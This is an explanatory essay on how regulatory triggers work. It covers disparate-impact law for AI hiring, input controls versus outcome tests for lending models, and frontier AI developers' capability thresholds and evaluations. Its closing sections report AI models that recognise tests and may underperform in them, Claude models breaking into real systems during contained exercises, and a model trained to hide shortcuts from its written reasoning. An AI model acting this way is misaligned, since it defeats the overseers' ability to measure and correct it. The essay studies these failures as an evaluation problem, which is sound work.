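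The reports were never the best evidence about AI screening, because they count employees rather than applicants and so can't be used to calculate a selection rate. The Uniform Guidelines matter more here because, under them, employers should keep records of how their selection procedures affect each group. An employer that stopped keeping these records would be much harder to challenge.

None of this repeals Title VII. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion guides the executive branch but doesn't bind the courts. *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026), also in the National Law Review, points out that private claims and state-law claims survive. A measured disparity can therefore still set off legal duties, but rejected applicants increasingly have to bring the claims themselves.

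Several states have moved the other way. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating in hiring, even unintentionally. California's rules, in force since October 2025, apply the state's discrimination law to automated hiring tools and require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025. California and Massachusetts also collect their own workforce data, but the law firm Jackson Lewis notes that state reporting largely builds on the federal system. Massachusetts, for example, asks larger employers for copies of their federal reports, so it would need a replacement if federal reporting ended.

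### Mobley v. Workday

The leading private case concerns Workday, a California company whose software screens applicants for many large employers. Derek Mobley sued it in 2023 after more than 100 job rejections. He and others who have joined the case say the software discriminates against Black, female, disabled and older applicants.

In 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case against Workday to continue on the theory that it acted as an agent of the employers that rejected the applicants, because those employers had allegedly delegated part of their hiring to its software. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants over 40 nationwide. On 22 June 2026 she ruled that California's discrimination law could apply to applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters there (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over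 AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). She also let a claim proceed that the software uses signs of disability or illness, such as gaps in employment, but dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

Workday says that the claims are false, that its tools consider only qualifications, and that it doesn't make hiring decisions. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

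Suing the vendor could reveal disparities too small to detect at a single employer. Suppose 100 employers each receive applications from 100 men and 100 women, and the same screener passes 50% of the men and 45% of the women. The z-score would be about 0.7 at a typical employer, too low to prove a disparity, but about 7 across all 100. Only the vendor, or a court that orders it to hand over its records, can easily combine the figures.

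The age claim is also the one least affected by the federal retreat. The Office of Legal Counsel expressly left age discrimination out of its opinion, because age classifications face less constitutional scrutiny than racial ones. But an employer can defend against an age claim by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier than proving business necessity.

### Should an unequal effect be enough?

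The case for effects-based liability is unusually strong for AI, because software has no motive and the employer may not understand its scores. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, argues that AI tools can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. Burrows chaired the EEOC when it began applying existing law to these tools. Under disparate impact law, the test is whether the tool measures what the job requires, regardless of intent. A rule that required proof of intent would not cover a screening tool that had learned to score applicants lower for career breaks.

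Opponents answer that a rule about unequal results pushes employers towards quotas. An employer that wants to avoid lawsuits can balance its hiring by race or sex, which is itself discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel considers this pressure unconstitutional when the government creates it, and cites New Haven's decision to discard its exam. The Office also objects to the cost of proving that a test is valid. The Uniform Guidelines list 34 essential items of documentation for a study showing that a selection procedure predicts job performance. Employers need such a study only if there is adverse impact. But the Office argues that almost every practice has some adverse effect on some group, and that employers have to analyse their results by race to find out whether there is one.

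The opinion would therefore keep disparate impact only as a way to uncover probable intentional discrimination. Selection procedures such as aptitude tests would count as job-related unless they were irrational or arbitrary. The applicant would have to prove that a specific practice caused the disparity and that an alternative would work equally well at no greater cost.

According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former agency leaders object that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence in *Ricci* that no other justice joined, and that its lenient standard contradicts both Title VII and Supreme Court precedent. The text of Title VII supports the second objection, since the 1991 amendment requires the employer to "demonstrate" that a practice is job-related. Presuming that the practice is job-related comes close to reversing that burden. The change would matter especially for AI, because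 to satisfy the other two conditions an applicant would need to know how the model works and what else the vendor could have built.

The worry about quotas is harder to dismiss when developers build the legal test into the software. Raghavan and Kim point out in the *Georgetown Law Technology Review* that courts use these statistics after the fact, to decide whether a practice deserves scrutiny, while developers use them in advance as a target for the model. A developer could reach a ratio of 0.8 by passing more women at the screening stage, knowing that interviewers would reject them later. This would raise the ratio without making the software any better at identifying who could do the job.

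Since 1991, Title VII has barred employers from adjusting test scores or using different pass marks according to race or sex. A developer therefore can't reduce a disparity in the most direct way, and generally has to change how the model assesses everybody, for instance by removing the penalty for career breaks from all applicants' scores.

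## Can discrimination be prevented by controlling the inputs instead?

Lawmakers could avoid disputes over unequal results by regulating which inputs a model may use. The simplest such rule forbids the use of protected characteristics, such as race and sex. A broader one also forbids close proxies for them, such as zip codes in a segregated city. Both are input triggers, because a lender that uses a forbidden variable breaks the rule, whatever the effect on its borrowers.

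American lending law already controls inputs to some extent. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex, marital status and, with some exceptions, age, even where the characteristic would help to predict who repays. In 2019 a man complained that his Apple Card had a credit limit twenty times his wife's. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, replied that its algorithms "do not know your gender". The same year, the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed letting lenders defend an algorithm by showing that it didn't rely on close proxies for protected groups, but dropped the idea in 2020.

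A regulator can check a list of inputs before anyone uses the model, without waiting for results or knowing any applicant's race. The lender has no numerical target to meet, so the rule creates no pressure for quotas. A promise to ignore race is also more credible with software, because a developer can delete a column of data, while a loan officer who has met an applicant can't forget what they look like. Some people would consider this procedure fair even if it left every disparity in place.

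*The Input Fallacy* (Gillis 2022), an article on how lenders price credit, makes the most detailed case against relying on input controls. Gillis argues that deleting the column that records a protected trait often achieves little, because the other columns contain much of the same information.

### A lender that never sees race

Gillis used records of mortgage applications from 1990, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston had supplemented with a survey. They are old but unusually detailed, with about 40 variables, including debts, credit history, the terms of the loan, and the applicant's race, age and marital status. The records show which applications lenders rejected but not which borrowers later defaulted, so Gillis simulated the defaults. She modelled how lenders' decisions depended on applicants' characteristics other than race, then scaled the results to match default rates from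 other research.

Her hypothetical lender trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on 2,000 borrowers and used it to predict the default risk of another 2,000. Riskier borrowers pay higher interest, so a gap in predicted risk between two groups becomes a gap in price.

The model never received race as an input, yet it still rated white applicants as safer overall. When Gillis also removed the ten variables most correlated with race, the gap between the median white and median minority applicant narrowed but didn't close. Part of the narrowing occurred because a model with fewer variables distinguishes between borrowers less well, so all its predictions move closer together.

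Gillis tested how well the remaining variables predict protected characteristics. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, her predictions scored 0.84 for whether a borrower was older than the local median and 0.90 for whether they were married. Together, the mortgage variables also predicted whether a borrower was Black more accurately than zip codes did, so banning zip codes, the best-known proxy for race, would have left the better predictor in place.

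A stricter rule would let lenders use only variables that a regulator had approved. When Gillis limited the model to a few traditional variables, its predictions became less accurate. Such a rule could also shut people out of credit if traditional variables describe them badly. In 2010, about 11% of American adults had no credit record, and another 8.3% had too little recent history for a commercial score. Records of rent payments might show that many of these people pay reliably, but a regulator that approved only traditional variables would exclude those records.

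The simulated defaults come from lenders' past decisions, so they may reproduce any unfairness in those decisions. The price gaps therefore don't show what a race-blind model would charge real borrowers. The predictions of age, marital status and race don't have this weakness, because Gillis made them from real applicants' characteristics. They probably understate how accurately a modern lender could predict these traits, since it may also have shopping histories or phone data.

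### How leaving race out can widen a gap

Removing race from the inputs can even increase a disparity. Gillis illustrates this with a simulation in which colleges discriminate against minority applicants, so a degree is a less accurate sign of ability for them. The invented numbers below show how.

Suppose 100 white and 100 minority applicants apply for loans. In each group, 50 are reliable and have a 5% chance of default, while the other 50 have a 15% chance. The lender can't observe reliability, but it knows who went to college. Among white applicants, 40 of the reliable ones and 10 of the others went to college. Because of discrimination, only half as many minority applicants did: 20 of the reliable ones and 5 of the others.

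| Applicants | Number | Predicted risk, using college and race | Predicted risk, using college only |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, college | 50 | 7% | 7% |
| White, no college | 50 | 13% | 11.8% |
| Minority, college | 25 | 7% | 7% |
| Minority, no college | 75 | 11% | 11.8% |
| **White average** | 100 | 10% | 9.4% |
| **Minority average** | 100 | 10% | 10.6% |

The two groups are equally likely to repay, and the model that uses race predicts this correctly. Without race, the model's predictions for the two groups differ by 1.2 percentage points. Lacking a degree says less about a minority applicant's reliability than about a white applicant's, but a race-blind model has to treat it the same way for both. Removing college as well would close the gap, but the lender would then predict a 10% risk of default for everyone, and reliable borrowers would pay more to cover the losses from the others.

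In other cases, removing race from a model's inputs does not change its predictions. Suppose one group defaults 8% of the time and the other 12%, and applicants' shopping histories reveal which group they belong to. A model given those histories can predict 8% for the first group and 12% for the second, with or without data on race.

Gillis argues that nobody can reliably tell from the list of inputs whether including race will narrow or widen the gap between racial groups. Where race itself predicts the outcome, for instance because discrimination at work lowers future income, a model that uses race will probably produce a wider gap.

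### Testing prices before anyone pays them

Gillis would therefore have regulators test what a model produces. Once the lender has built its model, the regulator would run it on a set of hypothetical borrowers and compare the prices for different groups. The regulator could keep the borrowers' details secret so that the lender couldn't tune the model to them. Gillis calls this an outcome test, but it can take place before any real borrower has received a price, so it is closer to an evaluation trigger than to the disparities in actual decisions that start a discrimination case.

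The test could be used to check two things. The first is whether similar borrowers get similar prices. To check this, the regulator has to decide which differences between borrowers can justify different prices, which is a moral choice as well as a statistical one. If it accepted every characteristic that helps to predict default, no price gap would ever look improper. If it accepted only income and existing debts, a lender could still use rent payments, as long as they didn't create a large price gap between borrowers with the same income and debts. The test is more flexible than a list of approved inputs limited to income and debts, which would forbid rent payments whatever their effect.

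The other question is whether the new model makes disparities larger or smaller than the method it replaces. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took a similar approach with Upstart, which uses machine learning to assess borrowers. In 2019 the bureau reported Upstart's own comparison of its model with a hypothetical traditional one. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants, and the average interest rate on approved loans was 16% lower. These figures cover applicants overall, so they don't show whether the gap between groups shrank. In 2020 the bureau required Upstart to report how accurate its predictions were for each group.

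Comparing with existing practice sets a low standard if that practice is bad, so Gillis suggests raising the standard over time as more lenders adopt the new methods. She specifies what regulators should measure but deliberately doesn't say how large a gap is permissible before they should act, because people still disagree about what discrimination law is for.

### Comparing the three kinds of rule formally

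The 2025 chapter by Gillis and colleagues asks more generally when a regulator should rely on inputs, the trained model or results. In their model, a firm sees training data τ and chooses a decision policy f. The conditions of real use, θ, then emerge, including who applies and how the economy performs. The firm wants profit, while the regulator wants to maximise its own payoff, U, which may include fairness. The regulator can choose between three kinds of rule:

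- A rule set before training restricts the data the firm may use, for example by removing race.
- A rule about the trained model requires f to belong to a permitted set, which can depend on the training data.
- A rule about realised outcomes penalises the firm if results, such as lending rates for different groups, fall outside a permitted range.

Gillis and colleagues assume that the regulator and the firm both know how well the training data predict later conditions, and that the regulator commits to its rules in advance. Checking inputs is free in their main comparison. Examining a trained model typically costs more than looking at results. The regulator can take away a firm's profit or impose a fixed loss, but can't set unlimited penalties.

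Their main result is that, if examining the model cost nothing and the regulator could understand it fully, rules about the trained model would do at least as well as the other two. The regulator could permit only the policy with the best expected result, given the training data:

f* = argmax E[U(f, θ) | τ]

It could also reproduce any ban on inputs by permitting only the policies that the ban would allow. Penalties for bad results can work less well because they also punish bad luck.

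In the example of a lender choosing between a risky and a conservative model, the regulator could forbid the lender from using the part of the data that predicts bad times. The lender would still choose the risky model, and the regulator would be no better off than with no rule.

The main result follows almost directly from its assumptions, since a regulator who understands everything at no cost can choose the model itself, so the exceptions are more useful. Banning inputs makes sense if examining models and outcomes is very expensive, or if the regulator objects to the input itself. A privacy regulator may not want a lender to read medical records even if doing so would make prices fairer. The chapter also cites Liang and colleagues, who found a case for banning inputs when the regulator cares much more about fairness than the firm does and already knows what it wants.

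Another exception is when a model is too complex to examine in full and the regulator sees only a summary. The summary has to cover whatever the firm and the regulator disagree about. Average predicted prices for each group would be a good start for finding discrimination, while overall accuracy would be nearly useless. Looking at results alone may be enough if the conditions of real use closely resemble the training data and penalties are effective.

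### Measuring a gap without knowing anyone's race

Unlike a ban on inputs, a test of disparities requires data on protected groups. US rules generally forbid lenders from asking about race, except for certain loans, such as mortgages, for which they must collect it. A credit card issuer may therefore be unable to calculate its own disparities directly.

Under Gillis's proposal, the regulator would supply the hypothetical borrowers used in the test, so the lender wouldn't have to record its customers' race. But the regulator's data would need to include every input the model uses, so a 1990 mortgage survey couldn't be used to test a model that relies on phone data. The hypothetical borrowers may also differ from the people who actually apply.

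Lenders can instead estimate race from surnames and addresses. These estimates are often wrong about individuals and can distort the measured gap between groups, though they may still reveal a large gap. The EU now allows direct measurement in more cases. Its AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

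### Measures of fairness that conflict

Even with perfect data, a regulator has to decide which gap between groups matters. Suppose a lender labels borrowers in two groups "high-risk" or "low-risk", and in each group half of the high-risk borrowers default, compared with a tenth of the low-risk ones. The labels therefore mean the same thing for both groups, but 20 of 100 borrowers in group A are labeled high-risk, compared with 60 of 100 in group B.

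Among borrowers who repay, 10 of 82 in group A (12%) and 30 of 66 in group B (45%) had been labelled high-risk. A borrower who would have repaid is therefore almost four times as likely to face a higher price in group B as in group A. Unless the lender can predict defaults better, it can equalise these error rates only by letting the same label mean a different risk of default in each group. Research that Gillis cites shows that common measures of fairness often can't all hold at once.

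This is a good reason not to write a single fairness formula into every law, but a weaker reason to prefer input bans, since a race-blind model can have the same unequal error rates. Banning an input avoids choosing between the measures, but it does not control the result. A test at least requires regulators to state which gap they will accept.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

The hardest objection is that correcting a disparity may itself be unlawful. In the college example, the model that uses race closes the gap by predicting an 11% risk for a minority applicant without a degree and 13% for a white applicant without one. They would pay different prices because of their race. Gillis thinks American lending law probably forbids this, even though the predictions are accurate. Some scholars she cites are more permissive about using race to reduce disparities.

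A lender may be able to avoid the problem by training many versions of a model with different inputs and settings, then comparing their accuracy and disparities. If two versions predict about equally well, the lender chooses the one with the smaller gap. This search for a less harmful alternative is the last step of a disparate-impact case, but here the lender does it before anyone has applied. Gillis and colleagues suggest a similar check as one of their tests for a trained model, which is whether a better one was available from the same training data.

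Suppose the lender in the college example obtains records of rent payments. In both groups, 40 of the 50 reliable applicants have always paid on time, and so have 10 of the 50 unreliable ones. A model that uses rent instead of college predicts a 7% risk for those who always paid on time and 13% for the rest. The average predicted risk is 10% in both groups, so the gap between them disappears. The model also separates reliable from unreliable borrowers better than either model that uses college, and it treats any two people with the same rent record alike.

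The improvement came from collecting better data, which the formal model leaves out because it treats the training data as fixed. A regulator who only asks whether the lender made the best use of its existing data would miss this improvement. Restricting lenders to a list of traditional inputs could prevent it.

The lender still has to look at results by race to choose between models, and the Office of Legal Counsel objects to pressuring employers into that kind of analysis. But comparing designs in advance is easier to defend than discarding results afterwards. In the New Haven case, the Supreme Court said that employers could still consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to people of every race. That ruling was about employment and doesn't settle how far a lender may go in choosing a model for its racial effects.

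Whether a lender has to search at all depends on which law applies, and federal agencies now give disparate impact a low priority. Consumer protection law might offer another basis for requiring a search. *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated lender to compare disparate impact with the law on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices, which regulators have also invoked against algorithmic discrimination. Under federal consumer law, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh, so an unfairness case doesn't have to begin with a gap between groups.

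A duty to search would also need limits. A lender that trains 1,000 models will find some that look fair by luck, so it has to check its choice on data from borrowers it didn't use to train or choose the model. Someone who trains another 1,000 may find a better one, and a rejected applicant could always argue that the lender stopped too soon. A workable rule would have to specify how much searching is enough and how much accuracy a lender must give up for a smaller gap between groups.

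## How do test results set off safeguards at AI developers, and can the results be trusted?

Gillis would have a regulator test a lender's model before the lender uses it to make loans. The developers of the most capable AI models already test their models before release, but each developer chooses the tests, interprets the results and decides what to do about them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found twelve companies with published safety policies when it compiled *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All of these policies use evaluation triggers of some kind, and most rely on capability thresholds.

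### What a threshold can measure

*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), published by the industry's own association, the Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes four kinds of threshold. A compute threshold is the easiest to measure, but it works at best as a first filter. A risk threshold limits the estimated probability and severity of harm, as aviation regulators do when they set an acceptable chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. AI has nothing similar to aviation's long records of how aircraft fail.

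The risk that a model adds is hard to estimate directly. Suppose ten groups a year try to make a deadly pathogen, a model raises each group's chance of success by one percentage point, and safeguards stop 99% of the attempts. The added risk is 10 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about one disaster every thousand years. But nobody knows how many groups will try or how well the safeguards will work against future attackers. A capability threshold avoids both problems because it depends only on how much the model could help, which a developer can test. However, it doesn't account for how people will actually use the model.

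The Forum's fourth kind of threshold is outcome-based, and Meta adopted it in February 2025. The developer starts from a result it considers intolerable, works out scenarios that could lead to it, and tests whether its model would uniquely enable one of them. Despite its name, this threshold is an evaluation trigger, because it depends on test results rather than an observed outcome.

### From a new model to a safeguard

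Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, the company publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of deciding that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks. An earlier version required testing after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or six months of improvements to a trained model. Under the new wording, Anthropic must judge a model's abilities before it knows whether it has to publish an analysis of them.

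Anthropic has thresholds for help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and the automation of research. Its staff assess the risks, and the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The decision needs approval from the board and the trust only if it relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose much of the risk anyway.

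If a model could help with known weapons, Anthropic promises filters against dangerous requests, rewards for people who find ways around those filters, and protection against theft of the model. For new weapons, it promises protections at least as strong over a wider range of requests. It recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry, under which developers should make a strong case that even well-funded teams couldn't reliably defeat the safeguards or steal the model. Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting that standard on its own, arguing that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI advances.

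Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires an assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. If the company trains that model further, it checks whether the new version has gained important abilities, and repeats the full assessment only if those gains could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. The assessment compares the model with "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. A model that crosses an "alert threshold" may reach one of these levels before the next assessment.

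At Google DeepMind, an alert leads to further analysis and usually to safeguards. But if the company decides that the model is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable, it can respond by changing the alert threshold. A model that reaches a critical level needs a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must accept the safety case before the model's external release. When assessing misuse risk, that body may consider whether a rival's model already offers the same ability with weaker protection.

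OpenAI's main policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), concentrates on three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. According to The Decoder, an ability counts as relevant only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new and irreversible. OpenAI sets a "high" and a "critical" level in each category. An internal advisory group receives reports on the model's abilities and safeguards, and the company's leaders decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

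| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What prompts an assessment | A regular report, or a significantly more capable model | A new frontier model, or a later version with important new abilities | Plans to release a new frontier model, or a significant change to one |
| Who makes the final decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal governance body | Company leaders, after advice from an internal group |
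| What a high result leads to | Filters, access controls and security, with a wider range of blocked requests at the higher weapons threshold | Safeguards, security and a safety case | Safeguards that leaders consider sufficient |

None of the three gives an outsider the final decision. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the latest changes but criticises the company's continued reliance on internal judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly objects that OpenAI's policy doesn't specify how confident the company must be that its safeguards work. Two developers could therefore find the same ability in their models, agree that it crosses a threshold, and still release them with very different protection.

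### Anthropic's decisions on biological weapons

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a tier of safeguards it had not used before. The tests described in Anthropic's *System card* (2025) included virology problems, questioning by experts, and trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. The tests didn't establish that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for ASL-3, but Anthropic couldn't rule it out. Its policy at the time required the safeguards unless it could show that a model was safely below the threshold.

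A trigger of this kind takes effect when it is uncertain whether a model is dangerous. It will sometimes impose safeguards on a harmless model, but a developer can't avoid it by running weak tests that find nothing conclusive.

By September 2026 Anthropic had two biological thresholds and no longer doubted that its newest models had reached the lower one. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model had reached "CB-1", the ability to meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model was below "CB-2", the ability to stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Three weeks later, Anthropic reached the same conclusion in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. The newer model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses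 that Anthropic had considered disqualifying.

So safeguards were applied in 2025 because of uncertainty, but in 2026 an uncertain judgement was enough to keep a model below the next threshold. The difference is smaller in practice, because Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with an expanded set of biological safeguards, and expanding them is most of what its policy promises at CB-2.

Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Anthropic asked experts to use the model on demanding scientific projects, including one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). According to system card passages quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In the bacteriophage project, 13 of 16 participants thought they couldn't have finished in the 16 hours they had without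 the model's help. Yet no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic again decided that the model was below CB-2.

Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants to know what score would have changed it. That is a fair complaint, because if each model is only a little better than the last, a company that compares it mainly with its predecessor can always find that little has changed. Mowshowitz also doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in advance.

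A developer can change its safeguards without changing the threshold that triggers them. Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two versions. Fable has strict biology and cybersecurity filters, while Mythos has fewer restrictions and is for vetted organisations. Anthropic set Fable's filters cautiously at launch, and they diverted questions, some of them harmless, to a weaker model in under 5% of sessions on average (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Two months later, it cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, though it still barred dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

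Anthropic also tests the filters themselves. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reported in October 2026 that the company had met its goal of building an automated system at least as good at finding ways around the filters as all the participants in its reward programme combined. But actual use can reveal risks that neither kind of test covers. In September 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, Anthropic blocked scientists who had used Claude in ways that could support weapons development. CB-1 is about people with only basic training, not scientists.

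### What happened when novices entered a laboratory

A model may score well on virology questions without helping anyone carry out an experiment. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt biology tasks in a real laboratory with either help from AI models or only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it, which was not a significant difference.

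These models came from the same period as Opus 4, whose results on written tests had worried Anthropic enough to bring in ASL-3. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on practical skills that a novice can't learn by reading a good answer. If so, written tests would overstate the danger.

The trial can't show that the models were harmless, though, because so few people in either group finished. If 10 of the 77 people with AI had completed the tasks, about twice the rate of the other group, the z-score used in discrimination cases would still have been 1.3, below the usual threshold of 1.96. The AI group also did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. A developer choosing safeguards on this evidence could reasonably lower its estimate of the risk, but it couldn't rule out that the models doubled people's chances of completing the tasks.

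Laboratory trials are also slow. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, developers had released stronger models, and the trial provides little evidence about models like Mythos 5.2. A developer that waited for such a trial before every release would know more about each model, but usually only after a more capable one was ready.

### A threshold based on the developer's own progress

If AI speeds up AI research enough, every other dangerous ability could arrive sooner. For this danger, companies measure their own progress as well as their models. Within a framework of capability tests, Google DeepMind sets a critical level at which a model "has been used" to accelerate AI development and progress has sped up substantially as a result. This trigger depends on an observed outcome, so it can operate only once the acceleration has started.

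Anthropic considers its threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers the threshold crossed if it observes or expects two years' worth of normal AI progress in one year, plausibly because of automation. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is 9-fold, so two years' progress in one would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

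In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that its internal measures didn't show a sustained doubling caused by AI. On 9 November it made the same judgement about Mythos 5.2, but said the judgement was uncertain. The next day it stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. The words "or expects" mattered because Anthropic based this statement on both its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the 9 November judgement and the filing can both be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is going.

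The filing's effects are less clear. Under Anthropic's policy, a model that crosses this threshold is "highly capable", and the company must get an outside review of any risk report that covers such a model and leaves out important information. If the company as a whole has crossed the threshold but no existing model has, that requirement may not apply yet.

The available measurements didn't settle the matter either. Mowshowitz objected to the judgement on Mythos 5.2 by citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic about 1.9 times, and perhaps as much as 3 times. The estimate is just below 2, but its range extends well above it. Anthropic also notes in its policy that faster research doesn't translate directly into faster progress, so even a precise figure for research speed would leave room for argument about the rate of progress.

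### How a test can miss an ability

A test shows what a model did for its testers, which may be less than it can do. Drawing out its full ability, which researchers call elicitation, takes good instructions, suitable software tools and enough attempts. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task once in every 100 tries on average. A tester who makes 10 attempts has about a 10% chance of seeing it succeed at least once, while someone who makes 300 has about a 95% chance. The tester would probably report that the model can't do a task that a patient attacker could get it to do.

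Google DeepMind tries to allow for this by giving models tools and extra computation during its tests. It accepts that others may put far more effort into misusing a model than it puts into assessing one. Anthropic's first policy specified 1% of compute for elicitation and a sixfold safety buffer between a model and the threshold. In 2024 Anthropic replaced these figures with general requirements, including one to match the efforts of likely attackers, because it found that specific methods soon became outdated. The general requirements are more sensible but much harder for an outsider to check.

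Practical problems can lower test scores, just as poor technique can. In the Mythos 5.2 exercise, teams reported significant operational problems that weren't necessarily caused by the model and sometimes came from the products and tools around it. Better software could raise the scores without any change to the model.

Outside testers usually have less time than the developer. METR examined Opus 5.5 through an ordinary software connection over 10 business days, using five tasks. METR (2026) said it was gathering evidence about AI research abilities, not checking whether Anthropic complied with any threshold. METR was not paid for the work, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final version. Anthropic then described external testing as consistent with its own conclusion about the threshold. That description may be accurate, but readers could easily think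 METR had verified the conclusion, which it did not attempt to do.

A test can also become too easy. If the best models score 95%, the remaining 5 points are too few to show how much better the next model is. This is a particular problem when a developer uses a test to rule out danger. A low score on basic virology questions is reassuring, but a high score may mean that the model is dangerous or only that it can recall textbook material. Once every new model gets a high score, the developer needs a harder test.

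The harder tests tend to involve experts, take days and have few participants. Even if each of the 32 participants in the two Mythos 5.2 projects had produced a separate report, and none had succeeded, the true success rate could still have been as high as 9% (with 95% confidence). Developers are getting less precise results as they move from large tests of easy abilities to small tests of the abilities that matter. This helps explain why Anthropic has moved away from fixed pass marks. According to a third-party summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, *Section 2*, Anthropic has since February 2026 put less emphasis on whether a model is above or below a line and more on an overall assessment of risk.

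Models also sometimes reach the right answer in an unintended way. In a correction to its results for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, Anthropic identified 11 answers that the model had reached this way. When it removed the leaks and ran those problems again, 8 answers were still correct, and the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. The effect was small here, but in a safety test with a few dozen attempts, 3 wrongly counted answers could change the conclusion.

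### Models that recognise a test

The most troubling way a test can fail is that the model behaves differently because it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this for years. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and the length of the drive. The car then ran its pollution controls fully, but on the road it emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

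Regulators had tested the cars in a laboratory under published conditions, which made the test fair, repeatable and easy to recognise. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. The first affected American cars were from the 2009 model year, so a trigger based on laboratory results had failed for about six years.

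An AI model could show a similar difference without anyone at the company intending it. Developers train models on tasks that resemble tests, so a model may learn which behaviour scores well and how to tell when it is being tested. It might act more carefully in tests than in use. It might also perform below its real ability in tests, which could lead a developer to conclude wrongly that it was below a capability threshold.

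Anthropic's analysis suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 could often distinguish tests from real use even when it didn't mention it, according to a passage quoted by Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model had appeared to improve on its predecessor because it mentioned less often that it seemed to be in a test. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that this awareness wasn't yet distorting the test results much, and predicted that later models would recognise tests more often and mention it less. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

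Mistaking real use for a test is also dangerous. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into three organisations' real systems during exercises meant to be contained.

Developers often look for these problems in a model's written reasoning, the notes it produces while working on a task. That evidence can easily become unreliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. The shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, which on its own would have suggested that the training was working.

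After the penalty, the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so someone reading its reasoning could have caught fewer of them. The penalty had partly taught the model to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning. This is gaming, as when companies adjust their figures, but no person planned it. It followed directly from penalising the visible sign of a problem. Google cited this case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

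If a developer finds signs of bad behaviour and trains the model until they disappear, it may have removed the behaviour or only the signs. To tell which, it needs evidence that played no part in the training, just as West Virginia's road tests played no part in Volkswagen's engineering. Monitoring after release can provide some, as can tests that the developer keeps from the people who train the model. An outside examiner with secret tests, as Gillis suggested for lenders, would be better protected against this problem but would still need enough time and access to draw out the model's abilities.

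### Developers who change their own thresholds

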